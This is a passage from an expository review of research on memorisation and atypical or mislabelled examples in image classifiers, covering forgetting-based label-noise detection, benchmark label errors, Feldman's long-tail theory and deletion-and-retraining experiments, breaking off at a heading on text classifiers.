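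With no other intervention, the atypical and noisy groups increasingly overlapped, and by the end of training the probabilities could not separate them. D'souza and colleagues then added data augmentation, which makes altered copies of pictures, here by randomly flipping and cropping them. The network became more confident on the atypical pictures, while the noisy ones stayed near the bottom of the ranking until late in training, when the network began to memorise them. When the researchers augmented every picture for three epochs and then only the 20 per cent with the lowest probabilities, the groups stayed separate throughout training.

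Augmentation adds limited information, since a flipped head-on aeroplane is still nearly the same picture. Better separation also didn't always produce a better classifier. On CIFAR-100 with the low-consistency pictures, test accuracy was 56.4 per cent with targeted augmentation, compared with 60.4 per cent when every picture was augmented.

*GradTail* (2022) uses each example's gradient, the direction in which it pushes the network's parameters, to look for the same division. A side view labelled "ship" pushes against the side views labelled "aeroplane", so its gradient points strongly against the average gradient. A rare example's gradient is close to perpendicular to the average, meaning that the two directions have little to do with each other.

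### Second-split forgetting

This difference between conflicting with the other data and being unrelated to them also explains the method that Maini and colleagues introduced in 2022. They split the training set at random into two halves and train a network on the first half until it gives every picture in it the assigned label. They then continue training it on the second half only, and check after each epoch which pictures from the first half still get their assigned labels. A picture's second-split forgetting time is the earliest epoch of this later training after which the network never again gives the assigned label. They compare it with the first-split learning time, the earliest epoch of the original training after which the network always gives that label.

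In simulated data, the network forgot mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones slowly. It never forgot complex examples, which came from groups with a weaker signal. Learning time did not separate the rare examples from the complex ones.

A linear model shows why. Training on the second half adds a weighted sum of its examples to the model's weights. With two classes, coded +1 and −1, this changes the model's score for an old example x by

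Δ(x) = Σ aᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

The sum covers the examples xᵢ in the second half, yᵢ is the label of each, aᵢ is a positive weight, and xᵢ · x measures how much xᵢ and x share features. If x is mislabelled, the second half contains many similar examples with the right label. Their terms add up and move the score towards the true class, so the model forgets the wrong label and predicts the right one. If x is rare, the second half contains nothing from its group, so the terms are small and tend to cancel. Their noise still builds up, and with unlimited training the model reaches a solution that depends only on the second half, so it eventually forgets the rare example too. A complex example keeps its label because the second half contains others from its group. The proof assumes that the second half has no mislabelled or rare examples and that different groups share no features.

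In their experiments on real pictures, Maini and colleagues randomly changed 10 per cent of the labels in both halves. On CIFAR-10, the network learned many mislabelled pictures at the same point in training as correctly labelled ones, but it forgot the mislabelled ones much sooner. To test the effect of complexity, they combined CIFAR-10 with the simpler MNIST digits. The network learned many of the CIFAR-10 pictures as slowly as the mislabelled ones, but the time it took to forget them clearly separated the two groups.

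The experiment on rare pictures used the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, each with five subclasses that had 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 pictures. Learning time correlated strongly with subclass size, but forgetting time hardly did. Forgetting time is therefore useful for separating out mislabelled examples but not for finding rare ones, which still requires learning time or a similar score. Even the smallest subclass left about 16 pictures in each half of the data, so the experiment didn't test pictures as isolated as those in the theory.

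Maini and colleagues summarise detection by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of mislabelled examples caught against the share of correctly labelled ones flagged by mistake, as the threshold for flagging changes. The area equals the chance that a random mislabelled example ranks as more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On CIFAR-10, forgetting time had an AUC of 0.94, compared with a range of 0.58 to 0.90 that the paper gives for first-split measures. The full results are less one-sided:

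| Measure | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of forgetting events | 0.781 | 0.580 | 0.300 |
| First-split learning time | 0.834 | 0.740 | 0.700 |
| Epochs with a correct answer, first split | 0.912 | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| Total confidence in the label, first split | 0.786 | 0.947 | 0.860 |
| Second-split forgetting time | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.865 |
| Learning and forgetting combined | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.926 |

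The range leaves out total confidence, which slightly outperformed forgetting time on CIFAR-10. Counting the epochs with a correct answer did better on CIFAR-100. The combined measure was best on all three datasets, including Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Forgetting events did worse than guessing on CIFAR-100, probably because networks learn mislabelled pictures so late that they have little time left to forget them.

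A detector with a high AUC can still flag more correctly labelled examples than mislabelled ones. For example, a detector with an AUC of 0.94 might catch 82 per cent of the mislabelled examples while flagging 10 per cent of the correctly labelled ones. Among 25,000 pictures with 10 per cent label noise, it would flag 2,050 mislabelled pictures and 2,250 correctly labelled ones. If only 0.5 per cent of the labels were wrong, about 4 per cent of the flagged pictures would be mislabelled.

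It therefore matters which correctly labelled pictures a method flags by mistake. Maini and colleagues tested this by removing flagged examples and retraining. With label noise, removing the earliest-forgotten pictures improved test accuracy, while removing the slowest-learned ones did little better than random removal. Without added noise, removing the slowest-learned pictures did more harm than random removal, and removing the earliest-forgotten ones did less harm. This suggests that flagging pictures by forgetting time removes fewer useful rare examples than flagging them by learning time.

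The method depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. At a very small rate, the network learns the second half without forgetting the original half, and at a very large rate, it may forget everything. At the usual rates, the scores correlated at 0.81 between random starts and 0.63 between architectures. But Seedat and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because it needs additional data, and they point out that its quantitative tests covered only uniformly random label errors. A car labelled "truck" is a harder case than a car labelled "frog", because it shares more with correctly labelled trucks.

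Early forgetting can also flag correctly labelled pictures. In the horse and aeroplane task, the network soon forgot horses against the sky, which had the right label but did not fit its background rule. Atypical pictures that closely resemble another class may also be forgotten early, and these are often the most interesting ones.

Later work has looked for better signals in ordinary training to separate these examples. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) proposes a measure on which hard examples tend to fall between clean and mislabelled ones. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) tracks the model's confidence to recover correctly labelled examples that have a high loss.

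In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compare two medical images, a harmless mole labelled as melanoma and a difficult but correctly labelled mole. The entropy, or uncertainty, of the network's predictions followed almost the same curve through training for both. To separate such cases, they sum the entropy across epochs, counting it as positive when the prediction matches the label and negative when it doesn't. The signed entropy of a hard example usually starts negative and turns positive, while that of a mislabelled one tends to stay negative. But it would also stay negative for a correctly labelled example that the network never learns to classify, so the most atypical images may still look mislabelled.

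### Label errors in standard test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how common wrong labels are in ten widely used datasets. They used a network's predictions on pictures it hadn't trained on. For each class, they set a threshold equal to the average probability the network gave that class on pictures with that label. A picture labelled "ship" whose probability for "aeroplane" passed the aeroplane threshold counted as a likely aeroplane. They used these counts to estimate the number of errors and flagged that many pictures, starting with those where another class's probability exceeded the given label's by the most. Five online workers then looked at each flagged picture, or at a sample of the flagged pictures in the largest datasets. If fewer than three thought the given label applied, the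 picture counted as an error.

The average label error rate was at least 3.3 per cent. The rate was 0.15 per cent for MNIST, 0.54 for CIFAR-10, 5.85 for CIFAR-100, 5.83 for ImageNet and about 10 for QuickDraw, a collection of doodles. These are lower bounds because nobody had checked the pictures that the method didn't flag. When experts reviewed a sample of unflagged ImageNet pictures, they found problems with 16 per cent of them, which raised the estimate for ImageNet to nearly 20 per cent.

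Many of these "errors" are ambiguous pictures. Of the 2,916 in the original ImageNet count, most workers agreed on a different label for only 1,428. They thought both labels applied to 597 and neither applied to 293, and they reached no majority on the other 598. Among the unflagged pictures, 9.1 per cent fitted two labels and only 3.2 per cent clearly needed the other label shown. When a picture fits two labels, a model's correct answer is valid, but it is marked correct partly because the dataset's creators happened to choose that label.

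Networks predicted the dataset's wrong label on 6.5 to 19.6 per cent of the 1,428 pictures with a clear correction. The 15 per cent in the worked case is based on this range. The true rate may be higher, because the method selects pictures where a network's prediction differs from the label. CIFAR-10 had only 18 pictures with a clear correction, and one network predicted the dataset's wrong label on ten of them.

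The large network NASNet matched more of the wrong ImageNet labels than any other network tested, and the small ResNet-18 matched the fewest. On the corrected labels, ResNet-18 was right 82 per cent of the time and NASNet 66 per cent. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks learn the systematic mistakes in the labels. Part of the gap may come from selection, since a ResNet-50 chose the pictures and proposed the corrections. Still, a network can be scored as correct on an atypical example because it has copied a labelling mistake.

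### Checking the labels

People can relabel the atypical pictures, or researchers can keep only those whose labels match a stronger model's predictions. The second option takes less work, but it introduces a bias against valid atypical examples. Northcutt and colleagues found that their method had flagged a correctly labelled picture of an aeroplane because it showed the view from the cockpit, with only part of the nose visible. Automatic filtering would have deleted it. Li, Zheng and colleagues note that checks by pre-trained models depend on how well those models generalise, and they may generalise poorly in specialised fields such as medicine.

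In the worked case, suppose that the stronger model accepts 553 of the 790 valid labels (70 per cent), including all 316 that the network under test gets right. Keeping only the accepted labels raises the network's measured accuracy on valid atypical pictures from 40 to 57 per cent, although the network hasn't changed. If the stronger model also accepts the same 32 wrong labels as the network, errors still make up about 9 per cent of the network's "correct" answers. The filter has removed many wrong labels, but none of those that were being counted as successes. This is a reason for caution with test sets built by model-based filtering, such as CIFAR-10-Neg, a collection of pictures on which models with higher ordinary accuracy tend to do worse.

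Human checkers also make mistakes. Workers in the ImageNet study spent about five seconds on each picture and sometimes accepted the suggested correction when neither label was right. One picture labelled "tick", with "scorpion" as the suggested correction, showed a camel spider. Experts did better on such cases but took 67 seconds per picture. Atypical examples are few enough to check at that speed. In the worked case, two experts could each review all 348 apparently correct answers in about six and a half hours, preferably without seeing the network's answer.

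## Theory: why a network may have to fit rare examples to generalise

Standard training fits both rare examples and wrong labels, which is a fault according to classical statistical theory. In that theory, a learning algorithm should balance its fit to the training data against the complexity of the model, so it should leave an isolated picture misclassified if fitting it would make the model much more complex. Feldman argued in 2019 that this policy loses accuracy when the data have a long tail. His argument is the main theoretical reason to expect that classifying an atypical training example correctly might improve accuracy on new data.

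### The model and its theorem

Feldman starts with an abstract model with N possible inputs, each standing for a whole subpopulation, such as aeroplanes seen head-on. Each has one true label and a frequency, which is the chance that a random example belongs to it. A learning algorithm, or learner, receives n labelled examples and then has to label new ones drawn with the same frequencies. It has no prior information about which subpopulations are common. The frequencies are drawn at random from a list π and rescaled to add up to 1, and the labels are drawn at random separately. In the most important case, the labels follow no pattern that the learner can find, so it can only guess the label of a subpopulation missing from its training data.

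For every learner A and every training set Z, Feldman proves that

err(A | Z) ≥ opt(Z) + Σ τ_ℓ · errn(A, ℓ), summed over ℓ = 1, 2, …, n

Here err(A | Z) is the learner's expected error on new examples after training on Z, and opt(Z) is the lowest expected error that any learner could reach with the same training set. The term errn(A, ℓ) counts the subpopulations that appear exactly ℓ times in Z and that A still labels wrongly. The price of each such failure is

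τ_ℓ = E[α^(ℓ+1) (1 − α)^(n−ℓ)] / E[α^ℓ (1 − α)^(n−ℓ)]

where α is the frequency of a random subpopulation and E is the average over the possible frequencies.

The proof uses the probability that a subpopulation of frequency α appears exactly ℓ times among n examples, which is proportional to α^ℓ (1 − α)^(n−ℓ). The quantity τ_ℓ is an average of α weighted by this probability, so it is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appears ℓ times. The model draws labels and frequencies independently, so the labels carry no information about the frequencies. The expected error is therefore a sum over subpopulations, where each term is the chance of a wrong label times the expected frequency. For a subpopulation in the training set, the learner has the true label and can bring its term to zero without affecting any other. Mislabelling one that appears ℓ times adds τ_ℓ to the expected error.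 The remaining error, on unseen subpopulations, is at least opt(Z).

### A case with 50,000 examples

Suppose a training set has n = 50,000 examples. Common views make up 80 per cent of the data, and the rest comes from two kinds of rare input. The first kind consists of 5,000 useful groups, each with frequency 1/n, such as aeroplanes seen head-on. The second consists of 250 million possible oddities, each with frequency 1/n², such as an aeroplane half sunk in a particular lake.

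| | Useful groups | One-off oddities |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of each | 1/n | 1/n² |
| Share of all data | 10% | 10% |
| Expected number appearing exactly once in training | about 1,840 | about 5,000 |
| Share of test cases that those account for | 3.7% | 0.0002% |

A useful group appears exactly once with probability close to 1/e, or 0.37, which gives the 1,840 groups. Each of these makes up 1/50,000 of the test cases, so a learner that does not fit any example seen only once loses about 3.7 per cent of them, though it gets a tenth of those right if it guesses among ten equally likely labels. Fitting the 5,000 oddities barely improves test accuracy, because almost none of them will appear again.

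Ideally, a learner would fit the 1,840 useful examples and ignore the 5,000 oddities, but it cannot tell them apart, because each has appeared once and the training data contain no other clue to its frequency. It can be sure of fitting the useful ones only by fitting all 6,840. Leaving a once-seen example unfitted adds an average of τ₁ = 0.27/n to the error, because about 27 per cent of these examples are useful. A second appearance would almost certainly identify an example as useful, since about 920 useful groups should appear exactly twice, while the expected number of oddities that do so is 0.05.

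Feldman proves that, however many once-seen examples there are, leaving them unfitted adds substantial error only if a good share of the data comes from subpopulations with frequencies around 1/n. Without the 5,000 useful groups, for instance, the training set would still contain 5,000 once-seen oddities, but leaving them all unfitted would add only 0.0002 percentage points of error. The Zipf distribution does meet Feldman's condition. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17 per cent of the examples appear once and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. For ten equally common classes, the lowest possible error is about 15 per cent, and a learner that doesn't fit the once-seen examples has about 7 percentage points more.

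Feldman also explains why the usual theoretical guarantees give no reason to fit these examples. A guarantee that doesn't use the list of frequencies must hold even if every example seen once is an oddity. Fitting them would then bring no benefit, so a learner that chose how much to memorise by minimising such a guarantee would fit none of them.

### From fitting an example to benefiting from it

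Real photographs almost never repeat exactly, so a subpopulation is a collection of different pictures. Feldman points out that one could change a learner's answers on all its training pictures, from right to wrong or from wrong to right, with almost no effect on its accuracy elsewhere. Fitting a training picture therefore improves accuracy on new pictures only if it also changes the learner's answers on similar pictures.

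He calls this condition coupling. For a subpopulation with ℓ training examples, the learner must give any particular label with similar probability to a training picture and to a random picture from the same subpopulation. The two probabilities may differ by at most 1 − λ_ℓ, so λ_ℓ = 1 means full agreement and λ_ℓ = 0 means that no agreement is required. The theorem then holds with λ_ℓτ_ℓ in place of τ_ℓ. If λ₁ is 0.5 in the worked case, the guaranteed loss from not fitting falls from 3.7 to 1.8 per cent.

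Coupling is complete for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training picture, provided that every picture is closer to all members of its own subpopulation than to any picture outside it. Feldman also proves strong coupling for some linear classifiers when different subpopulations point in nearly perpendicular directions. In his simplest example, roughly n² dimensions are enough to guarantee this for n training pictures, which means 2.5 billion dimensions for 50,000 pictures. He has no proof for deep networks, only an analogy based on their last hidden layer, which behaves partly like a nearest-neighbour rule and partly like a linear classifier.

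When a network correctly labels a head-on aeroplane from its training set, we can't tell from the label whether the picture belongs to a useful group or is an oddity, or whether fitting it changed the network's answers on other head-on aeroplanes. A high memorisation score doesn't tell us either, because Usynin and colleagues expect useful and useless tail examples alike to have one. The two kinds can be distinguished only by their influence on other examples.

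The theorem is about fitting labels, but when the other data don't help predict a label, a network can fit it only by memorising it. The average memorisation score equals the expected gap between training and held-out accuracy, apart from the tiny effect of training on one fewer example. A network with 100 per cent accuracy on training data and 80 per cent on held-out data therefore has an average score of about 0.2.

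Limits on memorisation cost some groups more than others. Feldman works out the effect of capping every memorisation score at 0.5, with ten classes and Zipf frequencies:

| Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Extra error from the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

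A group with less data or more variety loses about twice as much. Differentially private training imposes such a limit, and Feldman gives this as one reason for its lower accuracy.

Fitting rare examples can still reduce error when some labels are wrong. For an example seen once, the expected error added by not fitting it is multiplied by a margin, which is the probability that the given label is true minus the probability of the most likely alternative. If a fifth of the labels were replaced at random, the margin would be 0.8 in the worked case, and the added error would still be about 2.9 per cent. A learner should then fit the label of a lone head-on view even though it could be wrong. Memorising the label "ship" for the side view is unnecessary and may do harm, because hundreds of similar pictures show that the label is wrong.

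### How far the assumptions hold

Feldman assumes that subpopulations don't overlap and that all the pictures in a subpopulation share a label. This excludes ambiguous pictures, such as a speck that could be a bird or an aeroplane. He shows that a small overlap makes little difference. For larger overlaps, he argues only informally that seeing one example still raises the expected frequency of its subpopulation.

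The model allows some transfer between subpopulations, since similar ones may be likely to share a label. Fitting every correct label is still the best policy, but transfer reduces the memorisation needed. If side and oblique views already lead the network to the right answer for 60 per cent of the useful groups, not memorising would add about 1.5 percentage points to the test error instead of 3.7.

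Transfer can also lower accuracy. The basic model excludes this by assuming that the learner can change one answer without affecting the rest, but in a real network, fitting an unusual aeroplane might make the network misclassify some birds as aeroplanes. In the worked case, fitting the 6,840 examples seen once lets the network classify about 368 more pictures correctly in a test set of 10,000. That gain would disappear if the network misclassified just one more test picture for every 19 of these examples it fitted. The improvement that Maini and colleagues obtained by removing mislabelled pictures suggests that some fitted examples do lower accuracy.

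Li and colleagues note that the theory also assumes a low rate of label noise and a learner that can't tell valid atypical examples from noise. Extra information weakens the second assumption. For example, a million unlabelled pictures from the same source would contain about 20 from each useful group, but nearly every oddity in the labelled data would be absent. A learner that recognised the repeats could fit the useful examples and skip most of the oddities. The theorem applies to a learner with only the labelled data and the prior, so it doesn't rule out more selective methods for a learner with more information.

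The frequencies must also be the same at test time, because τ₁ is an expected frequency in the original data. A shift in the data can greatly raise or lower the benefit of fitting an example. If head-on aeroplanes go from 1 picture in 50,000 to 1 in 100, the benefit of fitting a well-coupled example rises from 0.002 per cent of test cases to 1 per cent. If the new source never produces head-on views, fitting that example has no benefit. The theorem doesn't predict which shift will occur, and coupling measured on clear pictures might not hold in fog.

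### Accounts in which fitting is harmless but not needed

Fitting every training example exactly is called interpolation, and several theories explain why it need not make a model less accurate on new examples. One way to picture this is a smooth rule with a narrow spike at each exception. The spikes make the training answers correct, but new images rarely land on one, so accuracy hardly changes. Feldman accepts that interpolating methods can reach the lowest possible error as data accumulate, but he objects that methods that don't interpolate do at least as well in the problems these theories analyse. The theories therefore don't explain why the most accurate image classifiers interpolate.

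Another proposal is that interpolation makes training faster. Feldman replies that networks take about as long to train whether or not they interpolate, and that nearest-neighbour methods interpolate without that kind of training. He also reinterprets a 2017 experiment in which Arpit and colleagues reduced networks' ability to fit random labels without much loss of accuracy on real ones. They concluded that learning doesn't require memorisation. But nearly all their networks still fitted the real training labels almost perfectly, while test accuracy was at most 78 per cent, which means that the networks had memorised many real labels.

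The spike account and the long-tail account can both be true of the same network. Fitting an odd example may create a spike that affects no other predictions, while fitting a head-on view improves predictions on similar images.

Recent theory has brought the two accounts closer. Earlier models of "benign" overfitting predicted that overfitting becomes harmful once noise is strong enough relative to the useful features, as is common in long-tailed data. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, observe that such harm is rare in practice. They let the noise differ between classes and find that a network can extract features from what the older models treated as noise, which improves its accuracy on long-tailed data. However, *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* (2024) proves that networks with close to the fewest parameters needed to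 memorise a dataset may generalise poorly, even with plenty of data.

Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025) appear to contradict Feldman outright, concluding in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* that memorisation is not necessary for good generalisation. They project a model's parameters at random into a much smaller space, round them, and project them back. For every learner in the convex problems they study, this gives a substitute that doesn't memorise and generalises comparably. However, they measure memorisation by how well the trained model reveals which examples were in its training set, and generalisation by the gap between test and training error.

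The worked case shows how much the second choice matters. Suppose for simplicity that the learner is wrong about everything it hasn't fitted. If it fits all the once-seen examples, it has no training error and 13.7 per cent test error, so the gap is 13.7 points. If it fits none of them, it has 13.7 per cent training error and 17.4 per cent test error. The gap is then only 3.7 points, but the classifier is worse. A small gap without memorisation is therefore compatible with Feldman's theorem, which concerns test error. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) also warns against too broad a reading of claims that memorisation is necessary.

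### How much of a rare example a model has to retain

Feldman's 2019 theorem is about memorising labels. A network might learn that a certain kind of view shows an aeroplane without storing the registration number on the fuselage. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) ask when a model must also store such irrelevant details. They define excess memorisation as the information a model holds about its training examples beyond what it holds about the group they came from.

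In their main case, the learner has to tell members of one group from background examples, and each example is a list of d numbers. The parameters are set so that two members of the group resemble each other only slightly in each number, but enough over the whole list for the learner to need only one example. Because the resemblance in each number is so weak, only a small fraction of the information a model stores about its training examples helps it label a new one. The model needs a certain amount of this relevant information to label the new example correctly, so it has to store far more that is irrelevant. It must store at least on the order of d/n bits, where n is now the number of training examples from the group.

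With d = 10,000, this requirement is about 10,000 bits for one example and 1,000 for ten, ignoring constant factors. In another of the paper's problems, where members of a group share exact values in a few positions, the requirement falls by a factor of four with each further example. When a dataset contains many groups, the smallest groups each contribute the most to the total. From a single picture of a head-on aeroplane, a learner can't know whether the windscreen or the shape of a cloud will recur, but with ten pictures the clouds start to cancel out. A correct answer on the only head-on aeroplane may therefore involve many details that have nothing to do with aeroplanes, even when fitting that example is useful.

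### New combinations of rare features

In Feldman's theory, memorising an example helps a network classify other examples from the same subpopulation. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) argues that memorisation may also help with examples that combine rare features never seen together in training.

The theory uses a linear model. Each example has d possible features, of which only a few are active, and its target is a weighted sum of the active ones. Feature i is active with a probability that falls roughly as i^(−α), so a few features are common and most are rare. There are far fewer examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the data. The learner uses the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

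This learner can recover the weight of a feature that appears only once in training. Many examples contain no rare features, and these determine the weights of the common ones. Most other examples contain a single rare feature. If the weights of the common features in one of these add up to 3 and the target is 5, the rare feature must have a weight of 2. If another rare feature is found to have a weight of −1 in the same way, the model can correctly add 2 and −1 when the two first appear together. The method fails if the two features always appeared together in training. The data then determine only that their weights sum to 1, and the smallest-squares rule assigns 0.5 to each, which would be wrong for either feature alone.

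Zhou and colleagues prove that, without label noise and with α above 1, the expected squared error is at most a constant times

s · (ln²d / (ns))^(1 − 1/α)

where s is roughly the average number of active features. For α = 2, four times as many examples halve this bound. The same bound covers shifted test data in which every example must contain a chosen set of rare features, provided that the set comes from the large majority of observed features that the learner can recover. With label noise, the error grows in proportion to the variance of the noise and to the number of once-seen features in the combination. The proof then needs α above 2, so that examples with several rare features are scarcer still.

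Zhou and colleagues tested composition in neural networks with a task built from MNIST, in which the network had to predict the sum of a stack of three handwritten digits. Low digits were common in the training data and high ones were rare. The 32,000 training inputs contained 77,435 zeros but only 955 eights, and the researchers varied the number of nines. Every test input included a nine, in handwriting absent from the training data, and most of the combinations were new. Networks that processed each digit separately before combining the results did well, but a network that mixed the three images from its first layer did much worse.

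A second experiment used even rarer inputs. The researchers chose ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, assigned them the values 0 to 9, and put one picture of each into the training data exactly once. Each test input contained two of these pictures. The researchers trained each network twice, once without weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and once with strong weight decay, which kept it from fitting the training data as closely.

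| How the network combined the digits | Test loss, no weight decay | Test loss, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of three separate outputs | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Linear layer on separate features | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Two-layer network on separate features | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| All three pictures mixed from the start | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Training loss stayed at or below 0.05 even with weight decay, so a slightly worse fit went with much worse results on new combinations. This supports the idea that memorised rare examples can be useful as parts. It is weaker evidence about recognising rare objects, because the test reused the Omniglot pictures from training rather than new drawings of the same characters. Weight decay also affects all of a network's parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memorising ten pictures.

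The successful networks also had the separation into digits built in, and the network that had to learn it failed even when it had fitted its training data. An ordinary photograph doesn't have the aeroplane, the viewing angle and the weather in separate channels, so a network has to learn to separate them. Zhou and colleagues add that memorisation can hurt composition if a rare feature is mislabelled or comes with a spurious correlation. A network that has memorised a head-on aeroplane against a blue sky could combine it correctly with fog only if it had stored the aeroplane separately from the sky.

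## Retraining experiments: what atypical training examples contribute

Feldman's theory predicts that a network loses accuracy on new data if it doesn't fit the rare examples in its training set. Researchers can test this by deleting those examples, retraining the network and measuring its accuracy on held-out data. Deleting any large group of examples usually lowers accuracy, because the network has less to learn from, so researchers also retrain networks after deleting the same number of examples at random. If atypical examples matter more than others, deleting them should lower accuracy more than deleting random ones.

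### Removing every memorised example

Feldman and Zhang ran this test in 2020 on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using the memorisation scores they had estimated from thousands of networks. They chose a threshold, deleted every training example that scored above it, and retrained. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet they used ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network. They repeated the retraining 100 times on the two smaller datasets but only five times on ImageNet, where one run takes about two days.

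About 32 per cent of the ImageNet training examples had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Deleting them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while deleting a random 32 per cent lowered it by about 2.6. Feldman and Zhang argue that the network loses little from random deletion because most of the deleted examples are easy.

The difference of 0.8 points amounts to 400 of the 50,000 test images. It is probably not due to random variation between training runs. On CIFAR-100, accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.28 points. If ImageNet runs vary as much, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of about 0.18 points, and the observed difference is more than four times that.

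The difference is still small for such large groups. The memorised group contains about 410,000 pictures, and the network got about 1,700 fewer test pictures right when trained without it, or one fewer for every 240 pictures deleted. Random deletion led to one fewer for every 315. The network got about 73 per cent of the test set right when trained on everything and nearly 70 per cent when trained without the memorised group, so most of its correct answers didn't depend on memorised examples.

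The 0.8 points may understate what valid atypical examples contribute. The memorised group also contains mislabelled pictures, which, as *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) notes, tend to have high memorisation scores. Deleting those pictures should raise accuracy, which would hide part of the loss from deleting atypical examples. The random group also includes about a third of the memorised examples, so the experiment doesn't compare memorised examples with only ordinary ones.

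The figure may also be too high. Random deletion takes about the same share of pictures from every class, but deletion by score probably takes more from the difficult classes. Pukowski and Lu (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Hard Samples on Accuracy Reveals In-class Data Imbalance*, found a correlation above 0.9 between a class's error rate and its share of the hard examples on three small image datasets. If ImageNet is similar, deleting the memorised examples also leaves the classes unequal in size, which may cause some of the extra damage. Deleting a random group with the same number of pictures from each class as the memorised group would have separated the two effects. *Datamodels* (2022), which tries to predict a network's outputs from the list of examples it trained on, describes the removal results as "some empirical support" for the long-tail theory, which seems about right.

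### Pairs of training and test examples

The theory also predicts that a memorised picture from a rare subpopulation will help the network classify test pictures from the same subpopulation and hardly any others. Removing a third of the data can't test this, so Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which one memorised training example had a large influence on one test example of the same class.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
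|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test examples in the pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test examples paired with a single training example | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

On ImageNet, 89 per cent of the test examples in these pairs had only one training example with a large influence on them. This matters to the theory because a learner can't distinguish the only example of a useful subpopulation from an oddity. MNIST has few such pairs, as expected for a dataset with thousands of similar digits in each class.

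The counts depend on the two thresholds that define a pair, a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15. Feldman and Zhang say that the choice of memorisation threshold matters little. They chose the influence threshold because repeated sets of CIFAR-100 runs then selected mostly the same pairs.

They used the same influence threshold, 0.15, for ImageNet, where they had 2,000 runs. The standard error of an influence estimate is then at most about 0.024, so the threshold is six standard errors above zero. ImageNet has more than 20 million same-class pairs with a memorised training example, but almost none should reach the threshold by chance if they have no real influence. A more likely mistake is to include a pair whose true influence is slightly below the threshold, such as 0.12.

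The threshold also leaves out influences that are real but small. A training picture that raises the chance of a correct answer by 2 points on each of 20 test pictures is as useful as one that raises it by 40 points on a single picture, but only the second appears in the table. If the ImageNet pairs have an average influence of 0.3, together they account for about 490 test pictures, or 1 point of accuracy, so most of the 3.4-point loss would come from weaker influences.

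On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang deleted only the training examples that appeared in a pair, which were at most 1,015 pictures, or about 2 per cent of the training set. Average test accuracy over 100 runs fell from 76.06 to 73.52 per cent, a loss of 254 correct answers. About 238 of these were on the 888 paired test pictures, where accuracy fell from 72.14 to 45.38 per cent. Networks trained on a random 70 per cent of the data reached 72.3 per cent, so leaving out 15,000 random pictures lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. Per picture, deleting paired examples lowered accuracy at least ten times as much as deleting random ones.

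Deleting these training pictures would do less harm on a new test set, because Feldman and Zhang selected them for their effect on this one. Suppose that each belongs to a subpopulation that makes up 1 in 50,000 pictures. A new test set of 10,000 would contain an average of 0.2 pictures from each subpopulation, whereas every selected training picture had at least one match in the original test set. Deleting the same pictures might then lower accuracy by about a fifth as much, or 0.5 points. Other memorised pictures would have matches in the new test set instead. The experiment is good evidence that a memorised example can determine whether a model classifies another picture correctly, but it doesn't show that the typical memorised example improves accuracy this much.

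Some of the pairs are artefacts of data collection. Feldman and Zhang found that pairs with an influence above 0.4 were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs taken together. For these pairs, a correct answer on the test picture shows little more than a correct answer on the training picture does. But more than 80 per cent of the influences were below 0.4, and in most of those pairs the two pictures looked very similar but did not come from the same set of photographs. Feldman and Zhang judged this by eye, although they chose the pairs they displayed by a fixed rule to avoid picking favourable ones.

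The results don't seem to depend on ResNet-50. On CIFAR-100, three other architectures produced similar sets of memorised examples and similar pairs, and the disagreements were larger when the networks differed more in accuracy.

### Why retraining the last layer was not enough

Feldman and Zhang tried a shortcut, retraining only the last layer, but it missed nearly all the memorised examples. The layer had more than 200,000 parameters, so it was large enough to memorise labels. Their explanation is that the earlier layers had already learned from the omitted pictures, and the accuracy figures fit this. Last layers retrained on 70 per cent of the data reached 75.8 per cent accuracy on the test set, almost the same as the 75.9 per cent of the network trained on all the data, while whole networks trained on 70 per cent of the data reached only 72.3 per cent.

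The shortcut still found 457 pairs with an influence of at least 0.15, but in most of them the two pictures didn't look alike. Later studies differ on where in a network memorisation happens. The survey by Wei and colleagues lists a 2021 study that places it mostly in the deeper layers, and another that places it in a small set of neurons spread over various layers. In either case, a removal experiment is informative only if the part of the network the researcher keeps has never been trained on the removed examples.

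### Text classifiers

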